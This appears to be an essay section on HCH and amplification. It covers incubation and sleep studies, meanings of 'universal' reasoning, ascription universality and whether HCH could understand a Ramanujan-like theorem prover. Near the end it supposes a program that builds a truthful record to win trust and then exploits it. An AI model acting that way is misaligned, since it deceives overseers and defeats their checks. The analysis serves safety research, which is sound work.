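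Schönauer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 77 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done and to solve classic puzzles. Some had a three-hour break between attempts, asleep or awake, and others had none. Neither sleep nor the break improved their success rate, and each accounted for less than 1 percent of its variation. But the experiment could reliably detect only effects that accounted for about 10 percent or more, so it would probably have missed Sio and Ormerod's average effect, which corresponds to about 2 percent. People also had only a minute for each puzzle before the break, which may not have been long enough to get properly stuck.

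Two studies of short naps contradict each other. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues, 2021) used the number task to compare people who stayed awake with people who reached N1, the lightest stage of sleep, or N2, the next stage. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) followed a similar procedure with a different task. Participants learned to sort clouds of moving dots by direction, and partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the answer. The researchers gave ninety people a twenty-minute nap break and analysed the results of sixty-eight. The table shows how many people in each group found the hidden rule.

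| Study | Awake | N1 sleep | N2 sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacaux and colleagues | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Löwe and colleagues | 10 of 18 (56%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 would help most. In their data, N2 was significantly better than staying awake (p = 0.038) but not significantly better than N1 (p = 0.1). They also couldn't assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who fell into deeper sleep may have differed from the rest in other ways. They don't know why their results differ from the earlier ones, though the tasks may have depended on different kinds of learning.

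### What a copy would gain from a break

None of these experiments involved anything like a copy in HCH, so applying their results to HCH is an inference. The two explanations that survive Gilhooly's review lead to opposite predictions.

If breaks work because people let go of a wrong approach, a fresh copy that has never tried to prove the conjecture by induction already has that benefit. A tree might then be better at reframing the question than a person who has been stuck for months. But the copy would have to receive the question without notes on the failed attempts, since these could act like misleading hints. It would also need some reason not to begin with induction, as Hugh did. To give it one, Hugh could vary the wording of each copy's question or attach a different example to it.

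If breaks work because the brain keeps processing the problem, copies benefit much less from waiting. Hugh is frozen while he waits for an answer, so his brain does no unconscious work, whereas a scientist who waits a week for a result may benefit from a week of it. A copy could spend some of its own time on a break, but even four minutes would leave a fifteen-minute copy with time for only two questions instead of three. A copy with an eight-hour day would easily have time for a short nap, but sleeping for eight hours, as Wagner's participants did, would leave it no time to work.

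Sio and Ormerod found that breaks help more after longer preparation. This fits either explanation, because someone who has worked longer on a problem may have more wrong ideas to drop and more material for unconscious processing. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, likewise say that the conditions known to strengthen the effect don't show how it works.

Löwe and colleagues raise a similar choice about sleep. It may weaken what people have learned, leaving them with a "clean slate", or it may replay their experiences and combine them in new ways. If sleep worked by replay, Löwe and colleagues would expect people to wake up knowing the answer, but people often find it only later. This favours the clean slate, though the researchers call that idea speculative. If it is right, fresh copies might get even the benefits of sleep without sleeping.

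Wagner and colleagues' control groups are evidence against this. One group first tried the number task in the morning after a normal night's sleep, which makes them the closest equivalent to fresh copies in any of these experiments. Only five of the twenty found the shortcut, the same as in the group that first tried the task in the evening after a day awake. This suggests that being fresh isn't enough, and that people have to work on a problem before sleep can help them see it differently. But the groups were small, and later studies have had trouble repeating the main result.

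## What "universal" means and how much time each sense needs

A copy doesn't have to be rested, fluent or clever to read one symbol and apply one rule. Enough of these copies can run any program, but most people who call HCH universal mean more than this. Christiano gives the word its most technical meaning in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding.

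"Universal" can refer to at least four claims. The first is that the copies can run any program. The second is that a person above some level of ability can reach any insight with enough reflection. The third is that a small stock of simple answers, used often enough, can produce any degree of intelligence. The fourth is that HCH knows whatever a simpler computation can be said to know. A limit of a few seconds per copy doesn't undermine the first claim, but it could easily make the other three false.

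### Copies that run a program

Suppose the copies share a memory, as in strong HCH, and follow a card of rules to run a Turing machine step by step. If each step takes twenty seconds, a fifteen-minute copy can carry out forty-five steps and a one-day copy 1,440. A program with a billion steps takes about 5.6 million hours of work either way. A longer time limit only reduces the number of handovers between copies, so a limit of twenty seconds would be enough.

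The rules can also be simple enough for a young child to apply. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a table with only eight entries, can run any program given a suitable starting row of zeros and ones. Each entry gives a cell's next value, 0 or 1, based on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

The science fiction writer Greg Egan suspects that something similar is true of minds. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he points out that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could program his 1988 Amiga to do anything his 2008 iMac could do except respond to events in real time. He thinks people could understand whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilization had to say, given "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

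HCH has enough copies to make up for limited patience, and its shared memory serves as the notebook. But Egan's conclusion is about understanding, while the fact about computers is only about carrying out instructions. A reader of the interview pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware, so the difference was entirely in the program. A player with that advantage can expect to take about 91 percent of the points.

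Another reader thought that understanding a complex relationship requires enough working memory to hold all its parts at once, which a notebook can't provide. This is a bigger problem for short-lived copies than for Egan's patient pupil. With years of practice, the pupil can learn to see familiar arrangements as single units, as chess masters do, and so fit more into working memory, but a copy that lasts fifteen minutes doesn't have time to learn this.

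In a later online discussion of Egan's remarks, a commenter argued that someone who spent a billion years emulating a superintelligence step by step still wouldn't understand it, and that only the Chinese room would. Yudkowsky had the same objection to large trees, so he ruled out running an artificial general intelligence by hand in his challenge about Hessian-free optimization. He was partly worried about safety, because even good people who were free to write a different symbol whenever they liked couldn't steer a program towards good ends without knowing what it was doing.

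Capability depends on somebody supplying the program. The copies could run a program that thinks like a brilliant mathematician, but they would have to find one first. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit programs, and a useful one would probably be far longer.

Christiano defended HCH on different grounds. He wanted to combine the copies in ways that made them more capable without setting off a powerful search for solutions that nobody had checked. He told Yudkowsky he wasn't arguing that a system must be well-behaved because its "neurons" are. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists as an open problem whether people can split up every task they care about without in effect building an artificial general intelligence out of "human transistors". So HCH's advocates would count it as a failure if the copies could succeed only by running a program they didn't understand.

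### A person above the threshold

According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees aren't universal reasoners but most people above some level of intelligence are. Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can implement any Turing machine by reflection, and concludes that it can reach arbitrarily complex insights if it reflects for long enough.

This definition conflates two claims. Yudkowsky imagined an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. If that is possible, a chimpanzee could presumably learn to do it too, and could then run any program. So if chimpanzees fall below Christiano's threshold, they must lack something else, such as the ability to find a useful program for themselves.

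Zhu's estimate that someone with an IQ of 120 could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2 billion years also depends on more than running programs. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a complete formal proof has a million symbols from an alphabet of fifty, which is probably too low. Anyone who can check a formal proof could find this one by writing out every possible string of a million symbols and checking each. There are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Turing universality guarantees nothing better than this. To bring the time down to 2 billion years, Zhu needs premises about how well people think.

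Zhu thinks someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's Last Theorem alone in 2,000 years, because people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But that progress took many people. Pierre de Fermat wrote down the theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles finished proving it in 1994. If 1,000 mathematicians were working at any given time during those 357 years, they did 357,000 years of work in total, nearly 180 times what Zhu allows. Most of that work had nothing to do with the theorem, so 2,000 years might still be enough. But the mathematicians also had different habits and blind spots, and someone who was stuck could read the work of someone who wasn't. One person working alone doesn't have that advantage, and neither do copies of Hugh.

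The thought experiment also assumes that each drop of twenty IQ points makes a person a hundred times slower. An IQ score describes how someone ranks among other people, so equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in ability. But the exact ratio hardly matters here. If each drop made a person a thousand times slower, the estimate would rise from 2 billion years to 2 trillion, and a tree in which every copy asks ten others would need only three more levels to supply the extra labour. The argument fails only if the ratio becomes infinite at some point because the slower person would never work something out.

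If Christiano is right about chimpanzees, "a hundred times slower" has to become "never" at some step. But the arithmetic continues past 120 without reaching such a step. Another drop of twenty points gives 200 billion years, and further drops eventually reach people who can't follow a proof, and then chimpanzees, still with a finite number of years. Zhu assumes that the change happens below 120 and gives no independent reason to think so.

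The ratio may also hold for most of the work but not all of it. Suppose that in one of the 2,000 years, the person with an IQ of 180 has an idea that the person with an IQ of 160 would never have. Then the second person could reproduce the other 1,999 years of progress, spending a century on each, and still not prove the theorem. Zhu answers that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones, so no single year contains anything out of reach, but this is harder to believe when nobody has found the chain yet.

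Yudkowsky gave an example of what a reasoner below the threshold might look like: a neural network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 rounds, lets it run for another 200 rounds, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, this doesn't help, because the network gets no outside signal about which moves are better. AlphaZero can keep improving partly because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the system being amplified could already become very smart in the limit.

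Christiano replied that even people with little time will converge on good enough answers to "the questions we face". This is a weaker claim than universality, since people might answer all the questions that matter to them and still be unable to understand some things. But he gave no argument for even this claim in that exchange.

### From one long life to many short ones

Even if Zhu is right about the 2 billion years, he has shown only what one very long-lived person could do. But that person would be somewhat like a relay, because after a few centuries she would probably have forgotten most of what she once knew and would rely on her notes. So anyone who accepts Zhu's argument has to accept that notes can carry mathematics across very large gaps in memory, at least if the reader has decades to absorb them.

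The history of mathematics supports this, since every mathematician began life knowing no mathematics, learned it from other people, and died within about a century. A forty-year career, with 250 eight-hour days a year, lasts 80,000 hours, which equals 10,000 lives of one eight-hour day or 320,000 lives of fifteen minutes. History therefore shows that a succession of people can produce a great deal of mathematics if each has about 80,000 hours, but it contains no example in which everyone had only eight hours.

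There may be a threshold for time as well as for ability. A relay keeps making progress only if each copy passes on more understanding than it received, and a copy with too little time may be unable to do this. The minimum time would depend on the person. Someone very quick might need a week and someone else ten years, and better lessons would help both. Whether people are above the threshold would therefore depend on how long each of them has.

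Even if a day were enough to learn calculus and add something to it, the next subject might take two days to learn. One-day copies can reach anything only if every subject they need, or at least every part that one copy has to understand, can be taught in a day with time to spare. Some subjects might take longer than a whole career to learn. The history of mathematics can't show whether such subjects exist, because past mathematicians only discovered mathematics that someone could learn within a lifetime.

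Christiano recognised the problem in an essay first posted in 2016. He imagined workers who last one day, have never seen calculus, and have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be nothing anyone could show such a worker to make them understand the theory within a day. The understanding would have to be spread over many workers, who would still have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. He said this sounded like a hard problem, though he was more hopeful about cousin_it's tree.

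The same essay defines an "obstruction" as a line between weaker and stronger systems that the weaker ones can't cross, however much they are amplified. One of its examples shows how a time limit could create one. Suppose Hugh's brain contains a random rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. To use the rule, Hugh has to hear the whole string at one bit per second, and then he just knows the answer. He can't explain it, and nobody can learn the rule any other way.

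A copy can hear at most 900 bits in fifteen minutes, so no fifteen-minute copy can hear the whole of a 1,000-bit string. Because the rule is random, its answers for shorter strings don't help. A tree of fifteen-minute copies, however large, therefore can't do better than a coin toss on a string of that length. Hugh can get the right answer by himself in about seventeen minutes.

A translator's feel for a long passage is a little like this rule, though nobody's brain contains exactly this rule. Christiano thought whether such an obstruction matters depends on what the inaccessible information is about. If the copies can't translate French, they can ask someone who can, but they may not know what to ask if they have lost something they need in order to think.

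### A billion short answers

Christiano deliberately gave up some of these abilities in his proposal for making amplification secure. He replaced the person with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. By Saunders's estimate of how much English fits into a set of that size, these queries would be up to about eleven words long, which takes less than three seconds to read.

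Christiano then asked whether enough copies of this overseer, combined through meta-execution, could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. He didn't expect them to solve every problem, since they would have to get much of their knowledge from outside.

If the answer is yes, the billion queries and their answers form what Christiano called a "core" for reasoning. A machine that only looked up answers in a table of them could, with enough look-ups, behave in arbitrarily sophisticated ways. At thirty seconds per answer, one person would need 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 working years, to write the table. In practice, a model would have to learn to predict most of the entries from a much smaller sample.

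Rule 110 is powerful with a table of only eight entries, but it does nothing useful unless someone puts a program in the starting row. Christiano's core would have to work without such a program. Given a question about physics and no instructions, the copies would have to work out what to try first, what a simpler version of the problem would be, and what to do after two failed attempts. Christiano expected a core to capture how people answer philosophical questions, not the answers themselves.

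He also argued that if people are universal at all, some core must exist, because all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would form one. This is much easier to accept than the claim that short questions can form a core, because a question that takes a lifetime to ask can contain a lifetime of learning.

For example, someone who reads 250 words a minute for 80,000 hours reads 1.2 billion words. A question of that length could include every textbook and exercise that a mathematician ever studied, followed by one new problem. The table's entry for that question would be her answer after all that study. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, there are about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such questions. So the table exists in principle, but only because each of its longest entries already describes a whole career. It doesn't help us decide what people with less time could do.

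Each reduction in the limit removes the entries that involve the most learning. A one-day table still has entries in which a copy studies several lessons and then applies them. A fifteen-minute table has room for one short lesson and an exercise. Eleven words leave no room for a lesson, so any learning has to take place in the shared memory, through the actions of copies who have learned nothing themselves.

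Christiano acknowledged that finding a small core seems to require a better understanding of intelligence. He guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 percent chance it will use an explicit core that people understand and a 50 percent chance it will use a messy one learned from people. Both figures assume that amplification works well, so neither is an estimate of how likely a small core is to be enough.

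More time wouldn't help an impoverished overseer much unless she could also read more. Someone who may read only eleven words can think about them all day, but she can't use the day to study a subject. Letting her read more would weaken the security that the restriction was meant to provide.

### Knowing whatever a simpler computation knows

Christiano later suggested a more exact standard, which he called ascription universality. A question-answering system meets this standard if it is better informed than any sufficiently simpler computation. He wanted this standard because people overseeing a powerful model need to know about anything harmful the model has worked out.

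One can find out what HCH believes by asking it. Most computations don't answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to them. If a chess program keeps choosing a certain line of play, one can assume it is trying to win and infer that it believes the line is good. A commenter gave the example of a sorting program that believes 5 is less than 6. Christiano's main condition is that the method of ascribing beliefs mustn't do the hard work itself. He admitted this was the most informal part of the definition.

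The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. Let E₁ be HCH's expectations, E₂ the expectations ascribed to the computation, and E those of an outside observer. HCH "epistemically dominates" the computation, from the observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. This means that whatever the observer finds out about what HCH and the computation believe, she still trusts HCH's estimate of X.

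Suppose HCH gives a lemma a 70 percent chance of being true, while the beliefs ascribed to a theorem-proving program give it 20 percent. If the observer sees both figures and settles on 70 percent, then as far as she can tell, HCH's estimate already reflects all the useful information in the program's beliefs about the lemma. If she settles on 50 percent, she thinks those beliefs contain useful information that HCH's estimate doesn't reflect.

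HCH doesn't have to be closer to the truth on every question. That would be impossible, because a worse-informed program will sometimes make a lucky guess, and learning a true fact can make someone's other estimates less accurate.

No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore compares systems by their computation budgets. In one application, he assumed that HCH with a budget of kN dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N, where k is a fixed number. Understanding a program may therefore take more computation than running it, but only by a constant factor. If k is 10 and the copies could run a program blindly in a million steps, ten million steps must be enough for them to have all the knowledge that can be attributed to the program.

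Some of the extra labour that a short time limit requires is a constant factor, which a larger k in this assumption would cover. In the earlier relay example, fifteen-minute copies needed about seven times as much labour as a single one-day copy because they had to read and write notes.

Other overheads grow with the size of the problem. If copies have to compare every pair of pages in a memory to notice a connection, doubling the number of pages quadruples the work, so no fixed k is large enough for every case. A person with months to learn the material might notice the connection without comparing every pair. A tree of short-lived copies could therefore learn everything that a program knows if given unlimited labour, but still fail Christiano's test because it needed too much labour.

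HCH also has to know everything the observer knows, or it can't dominate anything from her point of view. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano points out that severely limiting what people can read removes the knowledge they can use only when they see a large input. For instance, a fluent translator might trust an ordinary translation program over a tree whose copies never see a whole sentence. The tree then isn't universal by her standards, even if its copies reason well about everything they can see.

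One could judge the tree from the point of view of somebody with the same restrictions. A commenter objected that people have no obvious reason to trust such a limited judge. Christiano replied that someone who knows some chemistry should still be fairly happy with an AI if they were convinced that, knowing little chemistry, they would expect it to produce good outcomes. But he also considered this a flaw in the definition, which he expected to change.

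### Ramanujan and the numbered houses

Zhu applied this standard to a difficult case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* He imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. If HCH is ascription universal, it should be able to dominate this program. Zhu thought people could check Ramanujan's results by explicit reasoning, but he saw no reason why explicit reasoning should reproduce the intuitions behind them. He believed HCH would have to reproduce those intuitions to meet the standard, though he wasn't certain.

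The story about Ramanujan and the continued fraction began with a puzzle. On a street with houses numbered 1 to n, the numbers before house x have the same sum as the numbers after it. The task is to find n and x, given that n is at least 50 and at most 500.

Short-lived copies can solve this easily. The two sums are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

so the copies only have to find a value of n that makes the right-hand side a perfect square. There are 451 values to try. At one minute each, this takes seven and a half hours of work, and shows that n is 288 and x is 204.

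Ramanujan's answer covered streets of every length. The equation can be rearranged as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

which has the form p² − 2q² = 1, an example of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. The smallest is p = 3 and q = 2, and each solution gives the next by replacing p with 3p + 4q and q with 2p + 3q. This produces 17 and 12, then 99 and 70, then 577 and 408. The last pair gives the answer to the puzzle, since 2 × 288 + 1 = 577 and 2 × 204 = 408.

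A commenter thought that people exaggerate how mysterious this was, because an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost at once, since the connection is famous. Ramanujan's remark that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways apparently wasn't a sudden insight either. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who worked through the notebooks, says Ramanujan had written it down years earlier.

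This makes Ramanujan's thinking seem less alien, but it doesn't make it quick to learn. The same commenter attributed the speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours that mathematicians spend in one area. A fifteen-minute copy that has never heard of Pell's equation might find it in a library if somebody has already written about it, but an AI theorem-prover might rely on connections that nobody has written about.

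Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem-prover, working out how and why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He found it plausible that HCH could do this, but not with only a constant-factor overhead. The overhead might grow faster than any polynomial. The program might be convoluted and take a long time to understand, and the reason it works might depend on a theory that people don't have yet. For example, it might guide its search with an approximate solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. HCH would then have to develop a good theory of logical uncertainty before it could understand the program.

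The difference is enormous even if the number of steps needed to understand a program grows only as the square of N. A program that takes a million steps to run would take a trillion to understand, so k would have to be a million. For a program that takes a billion steps to run, k would have to be a billion.

Christiano had conceded part of this. If a program forecasts the stock market with an unfamiliar mathematical procedure, he granted, finding an argument for why the procedure works might be much harder than finding the procedure. An argument that people could follow might also be far longer than the program. But he didn't think HCH always needed such an argument. In his reply to the Ramanujan case, he said that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition simply "because it works".

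Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. If a theorem-prover had a similar record, HCH could check its past claims, conclude that it is usually right, and trust its next claim without knowing how the prover found it. Short-lived copies are well suited to this checking, since they can divide up a proof and verify it without sharing the intuition that led to it.

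HCH has to do more when the intuition also implies things that nobody can check. Suppose the program's reason for believing a theorem also supports ten other claims that the copies can't test. HCH can still trust these claims if "this program produces true statements" had a higher prior probability than "this program produces true statements only when someone can check them". The first hypothesis is simpler, which counts in its favour. But HCH shouldn't trust a program that tells the truth to win people's confidence and plans to exploit it later. The program's record would look perfect, so HCH would have to know what was going on inside it to detect the plan.

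In that situation, the copies can't avoid reverse engineering, and Wei Dai's objection seems right. How long each copy lives also matters much more here than when the copies check a record. To understand how an unfamiliar program reasons, someone has to learn a subject with no textbook, develop a sense of which parts matter, and perhaps realise that the program is answering a different question from the one people thought they gave it. A copy can check a line of a proof in a few minutes, but a person might need months to understand the program that found the proof. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about programs that design better programs, because HCH could first understand the designer and then follow its reasons for trusting the new design. He was much more worried about opaque computations that just work.

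A commenter suggested a weaker standard for one application, in which HCH would treat any program it couldn't understand within a budget of kN as a problem and accept only the rest. This standard doesn't assume that HCH can understand every program within that budget. But if Wei Dai is right about how much time understanding takes, HCH would have to reject the theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan, even if every theorem it had ever produced was true.
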